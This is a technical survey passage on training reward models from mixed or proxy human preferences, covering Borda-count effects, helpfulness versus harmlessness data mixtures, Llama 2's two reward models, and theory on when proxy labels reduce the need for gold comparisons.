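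Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero shows that, for every answer y,

average over other answers z of σ(score of y − score of z) = Borda count of y

The left side rises whenever the score of y rises. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

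For example, suppose gold raters always rank three answers A, B, C, while proxy raters always rank them B, C, A. Gold raters supply 60% of the labels, and the developer samples all three pairs equally often:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks B first, even though most labels are gold and A wins a majority against each rival. The fitted scores give A about a 42% chance of beating B. This happens because the proxy raters prefer C to A, which lowers A's score in every comparison. A would rank first with more than half the labels gold if the data contained only A and B, but including C raises that threshold to two thirds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, whose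 winner may not be the answer that beats every other head-to-head.

The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears. In the example, A would come first if C made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers instead of a third. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. An auxiliary source full of paraphrases of C would strengthen B's lead even though no rater had changed their mind.

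Borda count also ignores how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons learns to rank answers with this information low, although including it would benefit users more on average. Similarly, a physician's label against a fatal dosage counts no more than a crowd worker's label for a slightly warmer tone.

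No training method can fully repair this, because comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. But hidden context is harmless to the ranking if it acts like ordinary noise with the same distribution for every answer. Developers can also collect more than a bare choice. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* rated how much better the preferred answer was on a four-point scale, and Meta changed the loss to

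loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. This pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the rater saw a big difference.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one model

The theorem describes an idealised model, so its practical importance depends on how often real sources disagree. The early experiments mostly concerned helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for each. In ordinary conversations, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer. In conversations where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful answer, and the answer they rejected was treated as the better one.

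Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. This makes sense for harmful requests, where the answer that complies most fully is often the one that should be rated lower.

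Models trained on mixtures learned both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. In another test, Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

These results measure sensitivity to the mixture, not transfer gain. Because the total number of comparisons was fixed, every harmlessness comparison replaced a helpfulness one, so a drop in helpfulness accuracy could come from less gold data. The test with λ did not have this problem, but it compared one joint model with another.

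Siththaranjan and colleagues later used the same public dataset and trained one reward model on each half and another on both. They measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons. They also measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

| Training data | Helpfulness accuracy | Prefers the harmful answer |
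|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Transfer was negative whichever objective was treated as gold. Adding harmlessness data lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points, and adding helpfulness data made the model almost seven times as likely to score the harmful answer higher.

Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the labels depend on something missing from the model's input. In one version, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method can therefore reveal that a dataset mixes objectives even if nobody recorded the source of each label.

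Scoring each answer by the low end of its range of predicted scores can also make the reward model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with another version of their model, it preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 32.1% when they used the average. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2% with both methods, so using the low end did not recover the accuracy lost by pooling the preferences.

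### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2*, citing the trade-off that Bai and colleagues had found. It expected a single model to have difficulty doing well on both. After seeing the results, it added that a single model would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as choose the better answer.

Meta still trained both models on mixtures of data. Half of the helpfulness model's data came from other sources, and 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta chose these proportions after trying many, and found the 10% especially useful on pairs where both answers were safe. Ranking such pairs requires judging quality, so this is a plausible case of positive transfer to the safety model.

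The accuracy of the two final models differed much more on one test than on the other:

| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness test | Meta's safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety, while the safety model trailed by seven points on helpfulness. The training data may explain much of this difference, since the helpfulness model trained on a far more varied mixture.

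Meta also removed one source of contradiction before training by excluding every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Meta added a large amount of open-source data and observed no negative transfer. The open-source sets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta's own 1.4 million, though the training mixtures used only part of them. *Llama 2* gives no accuracy figures with this observation, so readers can't tell how small a loss Meta could have detected. Meta kept the data partly because it hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

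### Five datasets and four model sizes

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, ran a broader test with a baseline for each source. They used five public datasets: the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues, conversations from the OpenAssistant project (OASST1), answers to questions researched on the web (WebGPT), and summaries. They trained one reward model on each dataset and one on all five in roughly equal proportions. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives the transfer gain in percentage points:

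| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

The average loss in accuracy shrinks as models get larger and disappears at 7 billion parameters. But helpfulness and harmlessness lost accuracy at every size, and at 13 billion parameters only WebGPT gained. WebGPT was the smallest dataset, with about 17,000 training comparisons, so its gain fits the linear model's prediction that a target with little data of its own can gain the most.

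The smaller differences may be due to chance. With test sets of 901 to 2,352 comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.6 points. The small models' losses of four or five points are less likely to be due to chance, but the true losses in the 13-billion-parameter models could be zero.

Two features of the design also make the effect of size uncertain. The larger models belong to a different family, so better pretraining could explain some of the improvement. And all the models made one pass over their data in batches of 80. With about 40,000 comparisons per source, each baseline received roughly 500 updates and the joint model 2,500. If the baselines needed more training, the true transfer gains are lower than those in the table.

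### MORE

Zeng and colleagues' proposed remedy is MORE, short for multi-objective reward learning. They think of each source's reward as a part that all sources share plus a drift specific to that source, and they try to keep the drifts from accumulating. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch that contains comparisons from every source.
2. For each source i, compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss with respect to the head's weights.
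3. Choose non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to one and make the combined gradient Σλᵢgᵢ as short as possible.
4. Update the whole model, including the backbone, on the losses weighted by λᵢ.

The rule in step 3 is the same as MGDA's. Applying it only to the small head keeps it cheap.

Besides accuracy, Zeng and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. These are the averages over the five datasets:

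| Base model | Accuracy: separate models | Accuracy: plain pooling | Accuracy: MORE | Calibration error: separate models | Calibration error: plain pooling | Calibration error: MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
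| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

MORE hardly changed average accuracy, but it improved calibration at every model size. Zeng and colleagues observe that it produces smaller score differences than the single-source models do, which makes its predictions less overconfident.

The calibration results also weaken the case that larger models avoid the harm. At 13 billion parameters, pooling did not reduce average accuracy, but it doubled the calibration error. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder effect in their reward models, which were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness alone and slightly underconfident when trained on the mixture. This kind of harm does not show up in accuracy because the order of the answers stays the same.

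MORE has no gold source. It is designed to find a compromise across all five sources, which can reduce accuracy on any one of them. In the smallest model, it raised accuracy on summaries by 4.7 points relative to plain pooling and lowered it on WebGPT by 2.6.

### Mixing experiments since 2025

More recent experiments have found mixtures that work well, mostly under different conditions. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons each. The model trained on an even mixture of counselling and general helpfulness data had the best average accuracy across a counselling test and RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. That average favours a model trained on both kinds of data, so a developer who cares only about counselling would need the counselling score by itself.

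*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) studies DPO instead of reward models. It combines answers that the model itself wrote with answers from elsewhere. A balanced mixture outperformed either kind alone, both when a language model judged the results and on an average of eight benchmarks. The two kinds of data are defined by who wrote the answers, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness differ in what makes an answer better. The result is therefore closer to covariate shift, where the linear model also predicts that pooling helps.

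*AutoMixAlign* (2025) notes that the largest dataset has the most influence if every comparison counts equally, and that developers often run many experiments to find mixing proportions that work across tasks.

### What a larger model can fix

The benefit of a larger model depends on whether the prompt shows which standard applies. Suppose raters favour compliance with ordinary requests but refusal of harmful ones. If the backbone's only relevant feature is whether the answer complies, the head must give that feature either a positive or a negative weight, so the model will mispredict the raters' preferences for one of the two kinds of request.

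A larger backbone may also compute a second feature that equals compliance on harmful requests and zero on all others. The head can then give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2. Compliance adds 1 to the score on ordinary requests and subtracts 1 on harmful ones, so one head fits both sources.

Bai and colleagues suggest that their larger models do something similar, first identifying the kind of request and then scoring the answer accordingly. Another of their experiments supports this. They tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how far a prompt's features lay from those of the helpfulness data, and larger models' features separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones better. Given ten harmful examples, the detector scored a random harmful prompt above a random ordinary one 86% of the time with the smallest model's features and 94% with the largest's.

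Better features can also fix errors on pairs that every rater agrees on. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear head on fixed features can rank such a pair wrongly. The head has one set of weights for all comparisons, and weights that fit the many disputed pairs may misrank the agreed one. This can't happen if the model is free to score each answer independently.

However, a model that separates its sources may not have learned when each standard should apply. In the experiment with five datasets, summaries and chatbot conversations look quite different, so a large model could learn to recognise the dataset and apply that dataset's rule. It would score well on all five test sets, but it might apply the auxiliary standard to a new prompt that resembles the auxiliary data, even though the developer wants the gold one.

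### What a larger model cannot fix

No backbone can reconcile contradictory labels on the same prompt and the same two answers, because the input is identical and doesn't indicate which set of preferences a label came from. This conflict arises in the summaries that Chen and colleagues labelled for both quality and brevity, and in the human comparisons that Driss and colleagues had Gemini relabel. Driss and colleagues address it by weighting the examples, but giving each set of preferences its own head can also resolve it.

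Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, make the distinction precise. They compare a reward model's loss on the pooled labels with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the true pooled win rate of every pair. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss occurs when the features fail to distinguish answers that the raters treat differently, so richer features reduce it. The agreement loss occurs when no set of scores can reproduce the pooled preferences, however good the features are.

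Pooled preferences can be cyclic even if every source is consistent. Suppose three equally large sources rank three answers as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. In the pool, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this cycle, so its best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Features too coarse to tell the answers apart would give the same predictions. Replacing them with richer features therefore removes the embedding loss but adds an equal loss from fitting all the sources with one set of scores.

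Dong and colleagues go further and argue that an intermediate number of features is often best. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, an intermediate number often gave the lowest excess loss. But a sufficiently flexible head can always ignore an extra feature, so adding features can't raise the lowest loss the model could reach on the pool. The intermediate optimum probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores, and is weak evidence that developers should prefer smaller backbones.

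The loss on gold labels, however, can rise as the model fits the pool better. In the opening example, a small backbone that can't tell A from B gives each a 50% chance, for an average gold loss of 0.693. A larger one that detects whatever the proxy raters like about B fits the pool better by learning the pooled rate of 35%, but its gold loss is higher, at 0.926.

Developers can look for limited capacity and contradictory labels by training reward models of several sizes on the same mixture and comparing each with a gold-only model of the same size. If the gap in gold loss closes as the models grow, the smaller ones probably lacked capacity. If the gap persists or widens, that suggests contradictory labels, especially if it is largest on pairs where the auxiliary and gold labels disagree.

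## Under what conditions do proxy preferences provably help to learn gold preferences?

A reward model with one head has to compromise between gold and proxy labels. A developer can instead use the proxy labels only to teach the model how to interpret prompts and what sensible answers look like. The gold labels are then needed only to teach it which answers suit which prompts. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) give four conditions under which this reduces the number of gold comparisons that their theory requires.

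### Same prompts and answers, different rewards

In this setting, gold and proxy raters see the same kinds of prompts and answers. A starting language model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The two groups differ only in the reward function that determines these probabilities.

The goal is to learn a policy, not a reward model. Training rewards good answers but also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for a given reward function is

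probability of an answer ∝ (its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO learns this policy directly from comparisons. The two reward functions therefore define a gold policy and a proxy policy. Unlimited proxy comparisons would reveal the proxy policy exactly but leave the gold policy unknown, so a developer always needs some gold data.

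Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical example in which an experienced doctor provides a few prescriptions and student doctors provide many. Two patients in their twenties complain of morning headaches, and a 40-year-old teacher has a fever, nausea and back pain. The experienced doctor and the students all see that the first two patients have the same problem and that the teacher has a different one. But the students blame the headaches on stress and prescribe painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test because a headache that follows lying down can be a sign of something serious.

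The student doctor therefore groups the patients correctly but prescribes the wrong treatments. A model that learns this grouping from student doctors needs only a few expert prescriptions to correct the treatment for each group.

### The four conditions

A level set is a group of prompts to which a policy responds with the same distribution of answers. The condition of shared level sets requires the gold policy to respond to two prompts with the same distribution exactly when the proxy policy does. Zhu and colleagues expect student doctors to meet this condition, because they learn early on to pick out the relevant details of a complaint, but they don't expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

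The proxy policy must respond differently to prompts that an expert would answer differently, and training on raters who simply prefer longer answers can violate this condition. Suppose the starting model gives the same response to a patient with morning headaches and one with evening headaches. A preference for length leaves the two responses identical, while an experienced doctor would order a blood test only for the first patient. A correction that uses only the proxy policy's response can't tell the two patients apart.

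However, this condition depends on exact equality, and a real language model gives slightly different probabilities even for two phrasings of the same question. If neither policy gives any two prompts exactly the same distribution, the condition holds automatically, however poor the proxy raters are.

Image inclusion requires the proxy policy to produce every distribution of answers that the gold policy produces, though possibly for the wrong prompts. A student doctor who knows all the standard tests and treatments could meet this condition while assigning them badly, but one who has never heard of a specialised test could not.

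Inclusion can also fail because of differences in confidence. If the gold policy recommends a blood test with 99% probability for some patients, inclusion requires the proxy policy to recommend one with the same probability for at least one patient. Labels from many student doctors who disagree with each other may produce a proxy policy that never assigns such a high probability to any recommendation.

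The low-dimensional encoding condition limits how many ways the answers can vary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and answers of 100 fragments, there are about 10^470 possible answers, and a distribution assigns a probability to each. The condition requires that a code of D numbers, far fewer than 10^470, can specify any distribution the proxy policy produces. Distributions must also be similar when their codes are similar, and vice versa. This is plausible for medical advice, since few sequences of words are sentences and fewer still are medical advice. It is less plausible for a general assistant that also writes recipes, software and poems, because D might have to be very large.

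The last condition is that the map from proxy responses to gold responses is Lipschitz, which means that it can't change too abruptly. For any two prompts,

distance between gold responses ≤ L × distance between proxy responses

for some constant L. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student doctor whose doses are somewhat wrong but close to the experienced doctor's, or change in a similar way as the patient improves. The condition is in trouble if the student doctor recommends slightly more rest for each extra degree of fever, while the experienced doctor switches from rest to hospital at a particular temperature. Two patients on either side of that threshold look almost the same to the student doctor but need very different treatment.

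Zhu and colleagues say that crowd workers and adversarial raters can't be expected to meet this condition, but a consistent adversary seems able to. If the starting model gives all answers equal probability, a rater whose rewards are the negative of the gold rewards produces a proxy policy in which each answer's probability is inversely proportional to its gold probability. Prompts that are close under one policy are then close under the other, so the Lipschitz condition holds. The condition excludes raters who overlook distinctions that matter to the experts, but disagreeing with the experts about the answers doesn't by itself violate it.

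The theory's distance measure makes the condition harder to meet. The distance between two distributions is β times the largest difference in log probability over all possible answers, including absurd ones. If the probabilities of two plausible answers change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the distance is about 1.6β. If an absurd answer's probability changes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the distance is about 6.9β, although no user is likely to see that answer.

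In practice, the size of the constants matters more than whether the conditions hold. Any real system limits the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the policies share level sets and every answer has a nonzero probability, some L always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A single winding curve can also pass through any finite set of distributions, so even D = 1 is possible if the encoding is abrupt enough. The conditions are informative only if D and the constants are both small.

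### The gold policy as an adapted proxy policy

If the four conditions hold, the gold policy equals the proxy policy with one extra component inserted:

proxy policy: prompt → encoder → mixing layer → decoder → answers

gold policy: prompt → encoder → adapter → mixing layer → decoder → answers

The encoder turns a prompt into D + 1 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The mixing layer uses these weights to average D + 1 fixed points into a code of D numbers. The decoder turns the code into a distribution of answers. The adapter replaces the encoder's weights with new ones.

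For example, suppose D = 2 and the three weights stand for painkillers, blood tests and heart tests. The encoder gives both headache patients the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the adapter changes these to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Expert comparisons about one patient also correct the advice to the other, because the adapter receives the same weights for both.

The proof uses each condition once:

1. The encoding condition gives every proxy response a code.
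2. Image inclusion means that the same decoder can produce every gold response, so each gold response also has a code.
3. Shared level sets ensure that all prompts with the same proxy code have the same gold code. A function from proxy codes to gold codes therefore exists.
4. The Lipschitz condition prevents this function from changing too abruptly.

The rest of the proof shows that an adapter acting on the weights can implement the same function. The theorem holds for any exact decomposition of the proxy policy into these three parts, so training doesn't have to find a particular one.

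Step 3 needs only half of the shared level sets condition, namely that the gold policy treats two prompts alike whenever the proxy policy does. The reverse is unnecessary, and Zhu and colleagues drop it in their slides for the machine learning conference ICML 2025. They require the Lipschitz inequality for every pair of prompts, which covers the needed half because if the distance between the proxy responses is zero, the distance between the gold responses must be zero too. This leaves three conditions instead of four.

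The 2024 version contained no experiments. The slides add an artificial example in which each prompt is a list of five random numbers, there are three possible answers and D = 1. To get the proxy policy, they divide the gold policy's log probabilities by 5, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the gold policy gives the answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy policy gives them about 49%, 31% and 20%.

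This proxy is less certain than the gold policy but ranks the answers in the same order. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, even plain pooling would rank them correctly. The example shows that the conditions can be met, but it doesn't include errors like the student doctor's preference for the wrong treatment. It also can't show whether real raters meet the conditions, because it was designed to satisfy them.

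### Training in two stages

The theorem leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Train the encoder, mixing layer and decoder on the proxy comparisons with the DPO loss.
2. Freeze all three, insert the adapter and train only the adapter on the gold comparisons, again with the DPO loss.

Pooling the proxy and gold data can be unsafe even when the conditions hold. Zhu and colleagues point out that training on the combined data would give a policy close to the proxy policy, since proxy data is more abundant. The student doctor could satisfy all four conditions, and the pooled labels would still favour painkillers for morning headaches. The conditions guarantee that proxy data contains useful information, but the training method still has to separate that information from the proxy raters' mistakes.

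Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a method using both datasets at once could be more efficient. They use separate stages so they can count how many gold comparisons the second stage needs.

### How many gold comparisons the bounds require

Counting the candidate adapters starts with dividing the space of codes into small cells. An adapter can't change abruptly, so its approximate output in each cell is enough to describe it. With N cells and M possible outputs per cell, there are M^N candidate adapters.

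For any one candidate, the probability that its average loss on the gold comparisons differs from its true loss by more than ε falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to make such a gap unlikely for all M^N candidates at once is proportional to log(M^N)/ε² = N log M/ε². The number of cells, N, grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten cells in each direction, there are 100 cells in two dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred dimensions.

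Without proxy data, the theory has to cover the space of prompts instead of the space of codes. It represents prompts with a general-purpose embedding, which is a list of D′ numbers computed by an existing model. Leaving out some constants and the term for the allowed probability of failure, the numbers of gold comparisons in the two bounds are

with the proxy stage: (D/ε²) × (96L√D/ε)^D × log(96L√D/ε)

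without it: (D′/ε²) × (48L√D′/ε)^D′ × log(48L√D′/ε)

Here L combines the Lipschitz constants of the components. The table uses L = 1 and ε = 0.1:

| What the gold data has to teach | Dimension | Gold comparisons in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | D = 1 | 660,000 |
| Adapter only | D = 2 | 2.7 billion |
| Adapter only | D = 5 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| Whole policy | D′ = 100 | about 10^373 |
| Whole policy | D′ = 768 | about 10^3173 |

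The proxy stage greatly reduces the bound, but even the smallest number in the table is far larger than most gold datasets. The curated target set in Driss and colleagues' experiments, for example, had 3,000 training examples. Allowing an error of ε = 0.5 would reduce the requirement for D = 1 to about 4,000 examples, but that guarantee would be nearly useless, since a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of only 0.693. These formulas give developers a reason to expect savings when the gold correction is much simpler than the whole task, but developers can't use them to decide how many labels to buy.

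### Does the comparison establish a saving?

Both numbers are upper bounds. As with the general transfer bounds, a smaller bound with proxy data doesn't prove that training without it needs more gold comparisons. Statisticians have shown that learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function from noisy data can take exponentially more examples as the dimension grows. Proxy data may therefore reduce the number of gold comparisons needed for the most difficult gold policies, but Zhu and colleagues don't prove a lower bound for learning from gold preferences alone.

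The choice of D′ also makes training without proxy data look harder than it may be. An embedding might have 768 dimensions while medical prompts vary along only a few of them. Zhu and colleagues' proof first counts the cells that the prompts occupy, then replaces this count with one based on all D′ dimensions. If the prompts lay on a smooth five-dimensional surface, the number of occupied cells would grow with the fifth power of the resolution instead of the 768th, and most of the advantage in the table would disappear.

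The bound with proxy data assumes that the first stage recovers its three components exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation if the proxy dataset is much larger than the gold one. But the first stage must learn a whole policy from prompts, so the bound for learning a policy from scratch applies to it too. With D′ = 100, that bound is about 10^373 proxy comparisons. The theory therefore moves the exponential data requirement from expensive labels to cheap ones. Neural networks learn from far less data than this, whether they train on proxy or gold comparisons.

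If the first stage makes a mistake, the second may be unable to correct it. Suppose gold raters choose a blood test over painkillers 90% of the time for morning headaches and 10% of the time for evening headaches, and both complaints are equally common. If the encoder gives both complaints the same weights, the adapter has to respond identically to them. Its best prediction for either is 50%, with an average loss of 0.693, whereas a model that could distinguish the complaints would reach 0.325. More gold comparisons don't help, because the adapter doesn't receive the prompt itself. A model trained only on gold data does, and would eventually do better on these prompts.

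### What carries over to reward models

The theorem concerns policies trained with DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes DPO's key assumption as realizability, which means that the model being trained can represent the optimal policy exactly. A reward model only has to represent the reward, which may be simpler, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

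The conditions also don't translate directly between policies and reward functions, because a policy depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Suppose raters always prefer longer answers. Their reward function applies the same rule to a question about headaches and one about baking bread, but the proxy policy responds differently to each because the starting model does. The proxy policy can therefore distinguish prompts even if the proxy labels contain no information about them. In that case, the useful structure comes from the starting model, and the developer could have had it without any proxy data.

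The closest equivalent for a reward model is to train the backbone and a proxy head on proxy comparisons, freeze the backbone, and train a new head on gold comparisons:

proxy score = proxy head(features of the prompt and answer)

gold score = gold head(the same features)

To meet the equivalent of the shared level sets condition, the features must distinguish any two answers to a prompt that deserve different gold scores. Training on proxy labels doesn't ensure this, because feature drift can remove distinctions that the proxy raters ignore.

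The gold head must also receive the features, not just the proxy score. If the proxy score depended only on length, a head given only that score would rate two equally long answers the same, even if one gave a correct dosage and the other a dangerous one. The features might still distinguish the two, especially if the backbone retains what it learned before reward-model training.

Image inclusion has no close equivalent, because the gold head produces its own scores instead of reusing the proxy policy's decoder. The exponential growth may also disappear, because if the gold score is a weighted sum of the features, the number of gold comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, as in linear regression.

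None of this covers joint training with hard parameter sharing, where the gold labels also shape the backbone.

The baseline for a reward model is also stronger than the one in the theorem. Without proxy data, a developer can still train a gold head on the features of the original pretrained backbone instead of learning everything from scratch. Proxy training therefore needs to make those features more useful to the gold head. To test this, a developer can freeze the original and proxy-trained backbones and train a gold head on each with the same gold comparisons. If the head on the original backbone does better on held-out gold comparisons, proxy training has probably made the features less useful for the gold task. The developer should still compare the better head with a gold-only model whose backbone is also trained, since freezing the backbone may itself reduce accuracy.

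### Why a failed condition does not prove harm

Zhu and colleagues still describe their conditions as sufficient for the bound in the version published in 2025. If any condition fails, the theorem does not apply, and the proxy data may help or harm.

The dropped half of the shared level sets condition required the proxy policy to treat two patients alike whenever the gold policy does. Suppose the student doctor prescribes different doses of painkillers to the two headache patients, while the experienced doctor orders the same blood test for both. This violates the original condition, but an adapter can map both prescriptions to the blood test, so the violation does no harm.

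Proxy data may lower the overall loss even when a violation causes errors on some prompts. Suppose the encoder confuses morning and evening headaches, as in the earlier calculation, but headaches make up only 2% of prompts. The confusion raises the loss on those prompts by 0.368, which adds about 0.007 to the overall average. If learning from the proxy data lowers the average loss on the other 98% of prompts by more than 0.0075, the transfer gain is still positive. A reduction of that size is plausible with only a few hundred gold comparisons, but with a million, the gold-only model may have so little room to improve that the headache errors make the transfer gain negative.

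Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to guide data collection, since they indicate what expertise proxy raters need to share with the experts. For medical answers, this favours medical students over general crowd workers, even if both groups agree with physicians equally often. To look for violations, a developer can find pairs of answers to which the proxy-trained backbone gives nearly identical features and ask physicians to compare them. If the physicians consistently prefer one answer in a pair, the proxy raters have probably overlooked something that matters, and new proxy labels should come from people who can recognise it.

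## Is it safer to train on auxiliary preferences first and gold preferences afterwards?

In joint training, auxiliary labels influence the reward model until the last step. A developer can instead train on the auxiliary comparisons first and the gold ones afterwards, so the final steps use only trusted labels. The two-stage theorem of Zhu, de Souza and colleagues assumes this order, but with everything except a small adapter frozen in the second stage. Developers can also keep training the whole network in that stage. Whether that is safe depends on how much a small gold set can still change the network.

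### What the gold stage can change

In linear regression with more gold examples than features, the gold loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point. If the developer runs the second stage, on gold preferences, to convergence, the auxiliary stage has no effect on the final model and the transfer gain is zero.

The auxiliary stage therefore matters only if the developer stops sooner. Take the earlier example with 100 features and 300 gold examples, where the gold-only model has an excess risk of V = 0.125. Suppose unlimited auxiliary data has already taught the model the auxiliary weights exactly, and the gold stage stops at an average of the two solutions, with a share s on the auxiliary weights and 1 − s on the gold-only estimate. The expected excess risk is

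s²D + (1 − s)²V

where D is again the squared distance between the two tasks' true weights. For D = 0.405, where unweighted pooling hurt in every amount, the risk falls from 0.405 at s = 1 to about 0.096 at s = 0.24, then rises to 0.125 at s = 0. The stopping point does much the same job as λ in joint training, and the developer has to tune it on gold comparisons in the same way.

A reward model has far more parameters than there are gold comparisons, so some of what it learned in the first stage survives no matter how long the second stage lasts. With a linear head on fixed features, the gradient from a comparison is a multiple of the difference between the two answers' features. If the answers in every gold pair are equally friendly, gold training never changes the weight on friendliness, and the model keeps whatever weight it learned from the crowd workers' labels. There is also a formal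 proof that fine-tuning can fail to undo the effects of biased labels.

### Preference model pretraining

The best-known success with this order comes from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models on millions of public comparisons before fine-tuning them on a small target set. They called the first stage preference model pretraining and drew on three sources:

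- **Stack Exchange:** 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question, ranked mainly by votes.
- **Reddit:** 1.1 million pairs of comment threads under the same post, ranked by the votes for the final comment.
- **Wikipedia:** 1.4 million pairs of page sections before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, with the repaired version ranked higher.

The targets were comparisons of summaries, a test of choosing plausible continuations of a text, and five sets of ethical judgements. The baseline was the same language model fine-tuned directly on the target, so differences in accuracy measure the effect of pretraining. With 500 target pairs, pretraining clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still improved, but by less.

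Askell and colleagues got better transfer when they stopped ranking the two texts in each pair against each other. They replaced each pair, in which text A beat text B, with two comparisons. In one, A labeled "good" beat A labeled "bad". In the other, B labeled "bad" beat B labeled "good". Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised average accuracy on the targets by 5 points with 500 target pairs and by 2 points with 5,000.

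Their explanation is that rankings teach the model a detailed order, which fine-tuning has to correct if the target's order is different. They tested this on a target task of learning a random order of 676 artificial symbols. The pretraining data followed versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more swaps there were, the more target comparisons the model needed. With enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining, so putting the target data last did not prevent negative transfer.

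The gains on real data also depended on a second loss. During pretraining, Askell and colleagues trained the model to predict the text of the better answer as well as to prefer it. With the preference loss alone, pretraining helped when target data was very scarce but did worse than no pretraining when there was more. The text loss alone had almost no effect, while the two together helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss by itself favours trivial features, such as text length or how often certain words occur.

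### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how training can damage good pretrained features. This can happen when a developer adds a new head, with random or zero weights, to a pretrained backbone and trains both at once.

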